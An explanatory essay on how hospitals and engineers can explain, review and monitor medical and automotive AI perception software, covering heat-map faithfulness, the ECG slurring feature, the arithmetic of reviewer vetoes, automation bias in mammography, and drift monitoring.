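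*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) shows that choosing a mapping method by how well its maps match radiologists' boxes can mean choosing the less accurate account of the software. For 984 boxes radiologists had drawn around findings, the study divided each X-ray into a 16 by 16 grid, covered one cell at a time, and checked whether the cells that changed the software's score most were the ones the map ranked highest. Maps from a method called PACE overlapped the radiologists' boxes better than maps from an older method, at least under a loose standard for overlap. But the rank correlation between PACE's maps and the measured score changes was 0.047 to 0.069 lower than the older method's on all three types of network.

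Occlusion is an imperfect standard too. Suppose an X-ray has two shadows and the software gives the maximum score if it detects either one. Covering either shadow alone leaves the score unchanged, so occlusion suggests that neither matters. The cover itself may also change the score, because a flat grey square on an X-ray is unlike anything in the training data. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, lists this among the known pitfalls of such tests. It defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others.

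*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) uses a gentler change. It replaces between 1% and 20% of the breast's pixels with values blended from their neighbours, starting with the pixels the map ranks highest in one run and those it ranks lowest in another. If the map is faithful, the score falls further when the highest-ranked pixels are replaced first. A second test, which doesn't need a map, fills in the lesion from the surrounding tissue, does the same to up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast, and compares how far the score falls. This is usually the better test for a hospital to request, because it directly measures whether the software relies on the lesion.

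### When the reader sees nothing in the marked area

Even a perfectly faithful heat map may give its reader no usable information. Obermeyer and colleagues made one for an ECG and found that the end of the main spike in one view strongly influenced the predicted risk, but they write that the map "yields no further clues". A cardiologist could not tell from it whether the height, slope or length of that part of the trace mattered, or whether it indicated higher or lower risk.

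A map can help with an individual case only if it tends to look different when the software is wrong. In Carter and colleagues' study, 31% of the patients whom the ECG software flagged had a weak heart. If the map highlighted the same part of the heartbeat in every flagged patient, seeing it would leave each patient's chance of having a weak heart at 31%. Researchers can test for a difference by showing doctors the maps for correct and incorrect flags in random order and counting how often they can tell them apart. Some maps may pass this test when the sign is one that people can see. For example, a pneumonia map that highlights the patient's shoulder gives a doctor good reason to doubt the flag. Doctors seem less likely to recognise the wrong place for a sign that none of them knows.

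### Altering the signal until the prediction changes

Obermeyer and colleagues wanted a feature that a person could look for in an ECG. Comparing the ECGs of people who died with those of survivors would not isolate one, because two people's ECGs differ in many ways unrelated to risk. So they took a low-risk patient's heartbeat and changed it step by step until their model rated it high-risk.

The researchers used a second network that compresses a heartbeat into 512 numbers and can rebuild a heartbeat from any such set. For each of 56 randomly chosen beats, they calculated which small change in the 512 numbers would raise the predicted risk fastest, made that change and rebuilt the beat. They repeated this until the beat's predicted risk reached the 90th percentile, or up to 2,000 times. The second network keeps the altered beats close to the shapes of real ones, whereas changing the raw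 voltages directly might have raised the predicted risk through tiny disturbances that no heart produces.

The altered beats differed in several ways at once. Most of the changes were signs that cardiologists already associate with heart disease, such as a shift in the heart's electrical axis, the average direction in which the current flows. The unfamiliar change appeared in the view called aVL, where the voltage fell from its peak in a slurred line instead of dipping sharply below zero.

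The person who noticed and described this change could have picked one that had little to do with the risk. Dell and Rambachan say that the evidence for such a proposal has to come from data that the discovery procedure did not use. Researchers measure the named feature in that data and see how well it predicts the outcome. It then doesn't matter whether an expert or a neural network suggested the feature. Their examples include a study of American judges in which a model predicted from mug shots whom the judges would detain before trial. A similar procedure produced two names for what the model had detected, "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced", and both features predicted the judges' decisions in new data.

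For the ECG, Obermeyer and colleagues measured slurring as the average change in voltage from one sample to the next, ignoring the sign, between the peak and the end of the spike. If a sharp fall has the voltages 10, 4, −3 and 0, the changes are 6, 7 and 3, which average 5.3. A slurred fall of 10, 7, 3 and 0 averages 3.3. They also calculated a second measure, based on how abruptly the slope changes. Patients with low values had more sudden deaths in Sweden and more dangerous heart rhythms in the United States. In Taiwan the relationship was about as strong but not statistically significant, probably because the sample was small. The altered beats came from the initial Swedish data, not from the 40% of patients whose records the researchers had locked away, so the American records are the clearest new test.

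### How much the named feature explains

A referee asked how much of the model's performance came from aVL. The answer is in the *Peer Review File* published with the paper. The table gives the main figures, which come from an earlier version of the model. The last column shows how many of the 1.8% of patients with the highest predicted risk died suddenly within a year.

| Predictor | AUC | Sudden deaths in the top 1.8% |
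|---|---|---|
| Change in voltage, aVL | 0.58 | 1.4% |
| Change in slope, aVL | 0.58 | 1.6% |
| Neural network with aVL only | 0.79 | 3.0% |
| Neural network with all 12 views | 0.84 | 6.1% |

The rate among all patients was 0.5%, so the two numbers predict something. But each provides only about a quarter of the full model's advantage over guessing, and they leave out most of the information in aVL. The same two numbers calculated from another view, lead III, had AUCs of 0.61 and 0.63, so aVL is not special. The researchers told the referee that this had challenged what they believed, and that aVL was simply where people could see the change most easily.

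The evidence for the two numbers is also uneven. In the published paper, the relationships are reported as significant in Sweden and the United States. But in a table of the earlier Swedish results, with other ECG measurements held constant, the change in voltage in aVL was significantly related to sudden death and the change in slope was not. Both were related to dangerous rhythms.

Obermeyer and colleagues answer that the numbers are a rough proxy for the shape, and that the shape is only part of what the model uses and is meant to suggest hypotheses. That is reasonable, but it limits how a doctor can use the explanation. A flagged patient without a slurred trace may still be at high risk for reasons nobody has identified.

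The proposed reason for the feature is that scar tissue scattered through the heart muscle splits the electrical wave, so that it arrives in a disorganised way. Some patients had MRI scans on file, and reviewers who did not know the predictions found faint, widespread signs of scarring more often in the riskiest 10%. Only a biopsy could confirm this, and the study had none. Better evidence that the model detects an electrical problem comes from a test that did not require explaining the network. In Taiwan, the model predicted cardiac arrests caused by a disturbed rhythm with an AUC of 0.77, but arrests with other causes, such as lung failure, with an AUC of only 0.58. A model that only recognised frail patients should have done about equally well on both.

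### The dispute over explanation and reliability

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should build models whose reasoning people can follow, rather than explain opaque ones afterwards. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would be the model, so any simpler one must be wrong in some cases. In one of her examples, a photograph of a husky, the heat map of the evidence for "husky" looks nearly the same as the one for "flute". She denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate, particularly when the inputs are meaningful measurements.

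ECGs are a hard case for her argument because, in the comparison by Hughes and colleagues, the model that used ordinary measurements needed 555 of them to come close to deep learning. For images, developers can at least make the map part of the calculation. *MedicalPatchNet*, which its developers trained on 223,414 chest X-rays, scores each patch of an X-ray separately, so doctors can see which patches counted without a later reconstruction. They still have to guess what in a patch produced its score.

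Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam share Rudin's doubts about heat maps but draw a different conclusion. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), they describe a map that highlights part of a lung with pneumonia. The highlighted area contains the shadow a doctor would look for, but also the edge of the heart and textures no doctor would use. Doctors tend to assume that the software used what they would have used. To protect individual patients, they recommend thorough validation instead of explanations, but they consider explanations useful for auditing a system's behaviour across many cases.

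In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that an opaque system's demonstrated accuracy at a clearly defined task matters more than an account of how the system achieves it. He notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that how lithium works is still uncertain. Doctors have also adopted treatments based on plausible theories that turned out to be wrong.

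In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) call their version of this view computational reliabilism. They argue that people are justified in believing a system's results if the process that produces them is reliable, which people can judge from validation, robustness tests, the record of earlier successes and failures, and expert knowledge. This is meant to justify only the belief. They add that a doctor with good reason to believe a result still has to consider whether acting on it is right for the patient.

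Critics reply that reliability is only known for the populations and conditions in which someone has measured it. Suppose software finds 85% of weak hearts in general but only 20% of those in patients with a pacemaker, who make up 2% of the cases. Its overall sensitivity is

0.98 × 85% + 0.02 × 20% = 83.7%

which nobody would distinguish from 85% in an ordinary study. A doctor who relies on the overall figure for a patient with a pacemaker is badly misled. The comparison with aspirin also has a weak point, since a tablet contains the same chemical in every hospital, whereas a new scanner or filter can change what the software receives.

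London could rightly answer that the remedy is to test the software on patients with pacemakers. But patients differ in too many ways for any study to measure the error rate for every combination, so someone has to decide which differences are worth testing. Even an incomplete idea of what the software relies on helps with that decision. The idea may also be wrong, as London warns about theories in general, so people should use it to choose what to test and not to replace the test.

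### What an explanation adds to validation

Knowing that the ECG model responds to the end of the main spike suggests several ways it could fail. Pacemakers, some common faults in the heart's electrical system, and accidentally swapped arm electrodes all change that part of the trace. A hospital can check the model's error rates in patients with such faults, or record a few people with the electrodes swapped on purpose. A heat map that highlights something outside the body can also help researchers find a shortcut the model is using, but the model may still be using one if the map highlights the right organ.

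An explanation can also give a patient or doctor grounds for contesting a decision, which some laws are meant to allow. A heat map on an ECG gives them little to dispute. A named measurement is better, because another doctor can repeat the recording and find that the slurred line came from a misplaced electrode. The patient's strongest argument, however, may be the software's record on similar patients. If it has never been accurate for people with pacemakers, a patient who has one can object without knowing how it reached its answer.

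Sometimes the result is new medical knowledge. Changxin Lai, a biomedical engineer who reviewed the ECG study, told Scientific American that cardiologists had examined such traces for more than a century without finding this feature. In the same article, *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*, the cardiologist Sumeet Chugh says much more research is needed before such findings can be used to decide who gets an implanted defibrillator. Obermeyer doesn't recommend that either, and suggests using the output to choose patients for further tests, in which case "you don't have to believe the AI at all".

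Other researchers can also test the named feature without the model, by measuring the slurred line in their own hospital's old ECGs and checking whether the patients who had it died sooner. They could hardly reproduce the model's predictions without its weights, and one referee complained in the first round of review that the team had not provided them.

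## What human review adds when the reviewer cannot see the signal

Hospitals often respond to doubts about a perception system by having a person approve each output. For example, if software flags an ECG for a low ejection fraction, a doctor decides whether to act. But a doctor who rereads the trace sees only what was visible before the flag and cannot tell from it whether the flag is right, so a useful review has to draw on other evidence.

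### What a reviewer can still do

The doctor can check the input. The ECG may belong to another patient, or a nurse may have swapped two electrodes. Either error can make the output worthless, even if the software is usually accurate.

The doctor can also compare the output with other facts about the case, especially those the software did not have. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a screening centre where software flagged 1,345 examinations for an extra human review. Readers dismissed over half of them after looking at the women's earlier mammograms, which the software did not consider. They recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. The 11 do not include any cancers among the women they dismissed.

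The doctor can also order a second test, such as an ultrasound, or refuse to act on the output alone, for instance by declining to implant a defibrillator. A doctor who thinks the evidence is too weak for that step can refuse without believing that the output is wrong.

Amershi, Kamar and Kıcıman (2018), in *People and AI See Things Differently*, want systems to present their findings in a form that both people and machines can perceive. A car that detects an obstacle by lidar can highlight it on a display, and the driver can then check the road. With an ECG sign that nobody recognises, people have nothing comparable to check until an ultrasound is done. They also expect people and machines to make different mistakes, and cite a simulation in which combining the two cut human diagnostic errors by as much as 85%. But that figure depends on the team always knowing whose answer to follow, which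 is hard when people cannot see the signal.

### A limit on any judge

A preprint from October 2026, Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a short proof that looking harder does not help. Let P(s) be what a judge perceives when presented with case s, and suppose that the verdict f depends only on that perception, so that f(s) = g(P(s)) for some rule g. If the judge cannot tell case s from case s′, then P(s) = P(s′), and therefore

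f(s) = g(P(s)) = g(P(s′)) = f(s′)

A cardiologist who sees no difference between the ECGs of a weak heart and a healthy one must give both the same verdict. A panel of colleagues must do the same if none of them sees a difference either.

The proof does little more than restate its assumption, but it shows what would have to change. The case s includes everything the judge receives, so adding a blood test to the file may make the two patients distinguishable. Real perception is also less clear-cut than in the proof, since physicians can predict weak pumping from an ECG to some extent. A judge who tosses a coin can give different verdicts on identical traces (Mahran counts the coin as part of the input), but those verdicts carry no information about the heart.

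### The arithmetic of vetoes

Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time, and a reviewer who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones overrules 10% of them at random. Overruling a wrong answer makes it right, and overruling a right answer makes it wrong, so

accuracy after review = 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.855 + 0.005 = 86%

In every 1,000 outputs, the reviewer corrects 5 errors and creates 95.

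More generally, let a be the system's accuracy, v the share of outputs that the reviewer overrules, and w the share of those overruled outputs that were wrong. Then

accuracy after review = a + v × w − v × (1 − w) = a + v × (2w − 1)

Vetoes therefore help only if w is more than one half, meaning the system was wrong in most of the cases the reviewer overruled.

Justifying a veto is hard when the system is good. Right outputs outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1, so a warning sign justifies a veto only if it is more than 19 times as common among wrong outputs as among right ones. Suppose a reviewer notices signs of a poor recording in 40% of the wrong outputs and 2% of the right ones, a ratio of 20. The table compares four policies over 1,000 outputs.

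| What the reviewer does | Right outputs overruled | Wrong outputs overruled | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 950 |
| Overrules 10% at random | 95 | 5 | 860 |
| Overrules when the warning sign appears | 19 | 20 | 951 |
| Orders a second test when the warning sign appears | 0 | 20 | 970 |

Even with such a strong sign, vetoes gain only one correct decision in 1,000. Ordering a second test for the same 39 cases gains 20, if that test is always right.

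The one-half rule applies only when both kinds of error are equally bad. If missing a weak heart is ten times as bad as doing a needless ultrasound, a doctor should cancel a flagged patient's scan only when the chance that the flag is wrong exceeds 10/11, or 91%. In Carter and colleagues' study, 69% of flags were wrong, so a doctor who ignored flags at random would usually be right but would still do harm.

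Nina Kottler, a medical AI executive, told Knowable Magazine that if radiologists accept 99 out of 100 results from a tool that is only 95% accurate, someone should talk to them. That is sensible when the radiologists can see the finding. If they cannot, and a reviewer responds by overruling 5% of outputs at random instead of 1%, accuracy falls from 94.1% to 90.5%. A hospital learns more from recording how many overruled outputs turned out to be wrong than from the overrule rate alone.

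### When readers accept wrong outputs

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent judgement. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

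| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, suggestion correct | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The middle column gives accuracy with correct advice. If that advice helped, the gap overstates the harm from wrong advice compared with no advice.

These radiologists could see the tissue they were rating. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) cites similar results for pathology slides and chest X-rays, which experts can also read. With the X-rays, clinicians followed wrong advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. The bias may be worse when experts cannot read the signal, because according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to a machine's output as it becomes harder to check independently.

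In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. Some who changed their rating had noticed a finding they had overlooked, while others trusted the software more than themselves. When trainees changed only their confidence, trust was the main reason. This suggests that if reviewers cannot see the sign, and so cannot be alerted to an overlooked finding, their only remaining reason to change an assessment is trust in the software.

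Asking reviewers whether they trust a system is a poor way to measure how often they accept its mistakes. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), the participants, mostly nurses, reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI advice when classifying images.

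Software can improve decisions overall even if it causes some automation bias. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports a randomized trial with 105,934 women. AI-supported reading had a sensitivity of 80.5%, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, and both had a specificity of 98.5%. The software's benefit outweighed any harm from automation bias in that trial, but again the radiologists could read the images themselves.

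### When readers reject right outputs

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women after a first reader had marked them. The first reader was either one of five other radiologists or software from Hera-MI, a company listed among the authors' affiliations. The researchers randomly assigned the type of first reader and whether the reviewer knew which it was.

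After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, reviewers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision when that reading came from software, mainly because they removed more of its false alarms. Knowing the first reader's identity raised the share of cases in which they corrected an error from 13.6% to 19.1%. Across all 1,760 readings, they reversed the first reader 281 times. The first reader had been wrong in 213 of these cases (76%), so the reviewers' vetoes passed the one-half test. But in 13 readings, they dismissed cancers that the software had correctly marked.

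The reviewers could nearly always see what the software had marked. Two radiologists later reviewed 420 of its marks and found a visible abnormality in all but 23, none of which was a cancer. Dismissing every mark with nothing visible in it would have worked well in this study, but it would reject every correct mark from software that detects signs people cannot see.

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with nearly 55,000 women, replaced one of two radiologists with software. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports the researchers' concern that radiologists accepted too many of the software's wrong flags and too few of its correct ones. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports that, after a consensus discussion, radiologists recalled 14.2% of the women flagged only by a radiologist and 4.6% of those flagged only by the software.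 Among the women recalled, 3.4% of the first group and 22% of the second had cancer.

This could reflect unjustified distrust of the software, but the radiologists may instead have recalled flagged women only when they could see something suspicious themselves, which would raise the share with cancer among those recalled. Women who are not recalled normally get no further tests, so the two percentages do not show how many cancers the radiologists dismissed.

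### The arbitration study

A study by researchers at Imperial College London, Google and several British hospitals had 39 months of follow-up data on which women developed cancer, long enough to count such cancers. In British screening, two people read each mammogram, and further readers arbitrate when they disagree. Some centres also arbitrate when both readers want to recall the woman. The study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), took old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres and replaced the second reader's decision with that of Google's software. Then 22 readers, working in pairs, made 8,732 arbitration decisions, some with the software as second reader and some with the original human one. They saw the software's boxes around suspicious areas but no scores.

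The pairs overruled the software in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases where it had wrongly recommended a recall, and in 93 cases where the woman had cancer or later developed it. So 96% of these vetoes were correct, and the pairs avoided about 25 needless recalls for every cancer they passed over. A screening programme has to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable.

The vetoes also removed most of the early detection the software had offered. Before arbitration, the first reader or the software had flagged 32.4% of interval cancers, which appear between screenings, and 34.0% of cancers found at the next screening. After arbitration, those figures were 8.8% and 8.1%, compared with 5.9% and 5.5% when both readers were human. With the software, overall sensitivity and specificity were about the same as without it, and estimated reading time was 36% to 44% lower.

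Xi and Golden (2026), in Google's account, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, say the readers wrongly overruled the software in these 93 cases, and call for more trust and better explanations. But experts had recorded where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 women, and the software's boxes were often in the wrong place.

| What the software had marked | Women |
|---|---|
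| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and other areas | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only areas without the cancer | 36 |

In the last group, it was reasonable to reject what the box showed, and a clearer explanation might only have made readers more confident in rejecting it.

In the other cases, the readers may have been unable to see why the software recommended a recall, as Warren and colleagues suggest. Earlier mammograms may also have misled readers, who may have dismissed a flag because they saw no change. These mammograms were available for 75% of the 93 women, compared with about half of all the cases arbitrated with the software. But if a sign is invisible, two mammograms can look the same even though a cancer has begun to grow. Checking a flag against other evidence helps only if that evidence would look different when the software is right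 than when it is wrong.

This makes the arbitration study a better guide to invisible signals than the experiments by Dratsch or Sossavi and their colleagues, although it did not test whether readers could see each cancer once someone pointed it out. The study also had no effect on patients' care. Live trials can show what readers do when their decisions affect care, and the Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* says one such British trial, EDITH, will begin recruiting patients.

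There is less evidence for ECG software, where doctors usually cannot see the sign at all. In the Taiwanese trial, doctors who saw the alerts seem to have made better choices about which flagged patients to scan. Doctors may therefore add something by using information outside the trace, but the trial did not test that directly.

### Recording a judgement first

Reviewers can protect their judgement by recording it before they see the output. In the German screening study, the alert about a suspicious image appeared only after a radiologist had called the image normal. Eisemann and colleagues report that radiologists saw the alert 2,233 times and accepted it 1,077 times.

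When a reviewer cannot see the signal, the judgement they record should be about the patient. A doctor could estimate the chance of a weak heart from symptoms and blood tests, write it down, and then update it with the software's result. With the error rates that Carter and colleagues found, a flag multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.16, or about 5.3, and the absence of a flag multiplies them by about 0.18. If the doctor's estimate was 60%, an unflagged ECG lowers it to 21%, which is still above the 9% threshold for an ultrasound. If the estimate was 1%, a flag raises it only to 5%, which is below the threshold. The doctor doesn't have to decide whether the software is right, but the calculation assumes that the software is not responding to the same facts the doctor used.

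The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) also recommends an independent first assessment, structured checks for contradictions, and training on deliberately wrong outputs. When reviewers cannot see the signal, those wrong outputs have to contain errors they could still catch, such as a result based on another patient's ECG. Reviewers will also need new training after software updates, which Amershi and colleagues warn can introduce errors in situations where the old version was reliable.

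### Mandatory second tests

The simplest way to avoid uninformed vetoes is to make the second test automatic. A hospital could book the ultrasound as soon as the software flags an ECG, and cancel it only for listed reasons, such as a recent scan or the patient's refusal. Reminder emails were not enough in the EAGLE trial, where half of the flagged patients never had an ultrasound.

The cost depends on how many cases the software flags. If a screening programme had offered an MRI scan to every woman whose recall the arbitrators overruled, it would have scanned 2,400 women to find at most 93 cancers, or one for every 26 scans. The yield would probably be lower, because 52 of those cancers were found only at the next screening, three years later, and some may not yet have been visible on MRI. A hospital that cannot afford to test everyone the software flags should raise the cut-off, or let doctors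 choose patients by recorded facts other than the trace. It also should not expect the software to reduce the number of second tests. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) concludes that software for detecting collapsed lungs redirected the use of chest CT scans instead of reducing it.

### Authority to stop

A doctor can refuse to act on one output but can rarely tell from one case that the whole system has failed. A run of flagged patients with clear ultrasounds, or several unflagged patients with weak hearts, is better evidence, but different doctors may each see only one of those cases. The second-test results should therefore go to a named person, such as the head of cardiology, who can suspend the system without first proving what is wrong. That person needs a deputy for nights and holidays, and staff need to know whom to call. European law requires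 that people be able to interrupt high-risk AI systems. Doing so helps little if staff no longer know how to work without the software.

Stopping a system also takes time. Amershi and colleagues point out that someone reading a medical image may have enough time to check the machine's answer, while a driver taking over from an autonomous car may have only a split second. When there is no time for review, the named person has to decide beforehand under what conditions the system may run.

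## Checking the system while it is in use

A validation study covers one version of the software, one set of equipment and patients from one period, and all of these change. Some checks can run on every output before anyone acts on it, but they mostly catch bad inputs and impossible answers. Finding out whether the error rates have changed takes many cases and often many months.

### Bad and unfamiliar inputs

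The simplest checks test the sensor, so they can detect a faulty instrument but not an unusual patient. Some ECG machines pass a tiny current through the electrodes to detect one that has come loose. Hospital staff regularly check CT scanners by scanning a container of water, which should read zero on the scanner's scale.

Software can also compare each new input with earlier ones. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, simulated the monitoring of two commercial chest X-ray programs at two British hospital trusts. Some of them work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform. A neural network turned each X-ray into a long list of numbers, which they condensed to 27. They then measured how far each number was from its average, in units of its usual spread (z), and added the squares:

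T² = z₁² + z₂² + … + z₂₇²

The average T² is about 27, and X-rays with a T² above 53.3 were flagged. At one trust, 78 of 898 X-rays exceeded that threshold, mostly because of poor positioning, implants or image artefacts. The paper says 90% of the 78 had real quality problems, but its breakdown accounts for only 66 (85%).

The researchers set the threshold using the same 898 X-rays, at a level that just under a tenth of them would exceed, so the 78 flags don't show that the X-rays were unusual as a group. A hospital should set the threshold using images from the validation period, so that the share of images flagged can rise when something changes. The study also did not test whether the programs made more mistakes on flagged X-rays. Software may read an unusual image correctly or miss a weak heart in an ECG that looks ordinary.

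When an input looks unsuitable, the software can abstain from giving a result. The patient then needs another test. The display has to make the abstention obvious, because otherwise a doctor who sees no flag can't tell whether the software cleared the ECG or never processed it.

Other models can also judge each output. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) used a group of models to rate confidence in each output of a brain-bleed detector, without access to its inner workings. They tested this on 2,919 scans. This check is weak when the models make the same mistakes as the detector. In *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026) warn that a model used to check another model's description of a traffic scene can hallucinate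 too.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a range around an answer and guarantees how often the range will contain the truth, whatever network produced the answer. Suppose software estimates a patient's ejection fraction from an ECG, and a hospital compares the software's estimates with ultrasound measurements in 99 patients. Staff sort the 99 errors by size and find that the 95th smallest is 12 percentage points. For the next patient, the software reports its estimate plus or minus 12 points.

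If that patient comes from the same population as the 99, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, and if it is, the range contains the ultrasound value. An estimate of 60% gives a range of 48% to 72%, entirely above a cut-off of 40%. An estimate of 45% gives a range of 33% to 57%, which includes the cut-off, so the software should abstain and the hospital should order an ultrasound.

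The guarantee is an average over all patients, so it can hide errors in rare cases, as uncertainty maps can. It also fails under drift, when the inputs or their relation to the truth change after validation. Suppose the hospital buys new ECG recorders whose filters double every error. Only errors that used to be 6 points or less now stay within 12, which is about two thirds of them if the errors follow a bell curve. The software still reports a 95% range of plus or minus 12 points, because the method uses only the old errors. To restore the guarantee, the hospital has to repeat the comparison with ultrasound using the new recorders.

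### The echo a car should produce

A car about to crash has no time for a second test, but it can check whether an answer is physically plausible. Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier (2026), in *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar*, tested such a check. A neural network processes a single radar measurement and outputs a box that gives another car's position, size and heading. The check then works as follows:

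1. It calculates which sides of the claimed car would face the radar.
2. It divides the edges of the box into 10-centimetre squares and predicts how many reflections each square should return and how strong they should be. Wheels reflect more than bodywork, and a spinning wheel returns extra reflections because its parts move at different speeds.
3. It sorts the reflections that the radar received into the same squares and measures how far the two patterns differ.
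4. It turns the box in steps of one degree, up to 10 degrees either way, and repeats the comparison each time.
5. It keeps the heading that fits best.

The difference between the patterns is a Wasserstein distance, the average distance that reflections would have to move to turn one pattern into the other. Suppose half of the expected reflections are in the first square and half in the second, but the radar received half in the second and half in the third. Moving every reflection by one square makes the patterns match, so the distance is the width of a square, 10 centimetres. The check calculates distances for the position, number and strength of the reflections, rescales each to between 0 and 1, and adds them up.

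The results come from 1,192 radar measurements that the researchers had not used to develop the check.

| | Network alone | Network with check |
|---|---|---|
| Average heading error | 3.50° | 2.84° |
| Errors below 2° | 34.5% | 41.8% |
| Errors of 5° or more | 23.7% | 15.9% |
| Error exceeded in 5% of measurements | 11.2° | 9.4° |

The researchers used one test car, indoors, and tuned the check to one radar. When they gave the check the true heading, it still changed that heading by 3.35° on average, so a correction of a few degrees is not evidence that the network was wrong.

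The check also picks a heading even when none fits well. It rescales the distances within each measurement, so its scores only rank the headings against each other. If the network reported a car that wasn't there, the check would still give it the heading that best matched the reflections. Rejecting the car would require a limit on the distances before rescaling, which the study did not test. ECG software has no equivalent check, because nobody can yet calculate the trace that a given weak heart should produce.

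### A second kind of sensor

The radar check uses the same reflections as the network, so a misaligned radar would mislead both. A second kind of sensor, such as a camera, gives better protection. If each sensor misses 1% of obstacles, and the misses are independent, both miss

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

A common-cause failure is one cause that makes several supposedly separate checks fail together. It might be a shared power supply, a faulty software update or an obstacle that neither system's developers included in the training data. Suppose one in ten of each sensor's misses has such a cause. Then both miss 0.1% of obstacles for that reason, and the other misses coincide only by chance:

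0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.00108, or about 0.11%

Because the two sensors share a weakness, together they miss about 1,080 obstacles in a million instead of 100. Adding a third sensor with the same weakness would reduce this only to about 1,001, so engineers gain more by removing the shared weakness.

They also have to decide what happens when the sensors disagree. If either one can trigger the brakes, the car more often brakes when it doesn't need to. If both have to agree, the car fails to brake for about 1.9% of obstacles, more than with one sensor alone.

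### Watching for changes over time

Staff can run stored cases with known answers through the system every morning. Frozen software should give the same output each time, so a difference means someone has changed the software or its settings. Running a stored ECG does not test the recorder, though. A test object can be used to check the equipment, but it does not show whether the patients have changed.

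Staff can also track how often the software reports each finding. Luis and colleagues used a cumulative sum, a running total of the evidence for a change. Suppose a finding should appear on 10% of X-rays, and staff want to know if its odds double, which would raise the share to 18%. The total then changes by

+ln(0.182 ÷ 0.100) = +0.60 for an X-ray with the finding

+ln(0.818 ÷ 0.900) = −0.095 for an X-ray without it

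Over 100 X-rays, the total falls by about 2.6 if the rate is still 10% and rises by about 3 if it has reached 18%. In the usual version, the total never goes below zero, and an alarm sounds when it reaches a set limit.

Luis and colleagues adjusted the expected rate for each patient's age and sex, and ran such charts for both programs at one trust. They got three alarms for one program and one for the other. They acknowledge that some of these may be due to chance. Each chart had a 5% risk of a false alarm, so a program with 20 findings, each with one chart for increases and one for decreases, should produce two false alarms on average.

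A system's outputs can stay steady while its accuracy falls. Software that flags 8% of patients, half of them correctly, might still flag 8% a year later but be right about only a quarter of them. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore want separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for loss of performance. Only the performance tests require knowing the correct answers, at least for a sample of cases.

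### What monitoring has caught

Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for monitoring after deployment. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026), from the Mayo Clinic, gives one of the more detailed accounts of monitoring in practice. The clinic's radiology department runs 17 of its own programs more than 10,000 times a week, mostly to outline organs or process images. It introduced the first in 2019 but did not monitor them systematically until 2024.

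Weekly counts showed that two programs had stopped running. In one case, someone had changed the name of a scan series, so the images no longer reached the program. In the other, a change to the computer systems had cut off the program's supply of images, and the department retired the program because it already had an alternative.

A third program, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, kept failing on some CT scans. Staff reported the failures one by one, and each looked different. The annual review showed that most came from new scanners, whose images were often too large and too thinly sliced for the program to handle. When the program failed, specialists had to outline the arteries by hand, and the median turnaround rose from 19 to 44 minutes. The department stopped sending it such images and began developing a new version.

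In all three cases, the program produced no output, and staff can notice this without knowing the right answer. The account does not describe any monitoring that detected a rise in wrong diagnoses.

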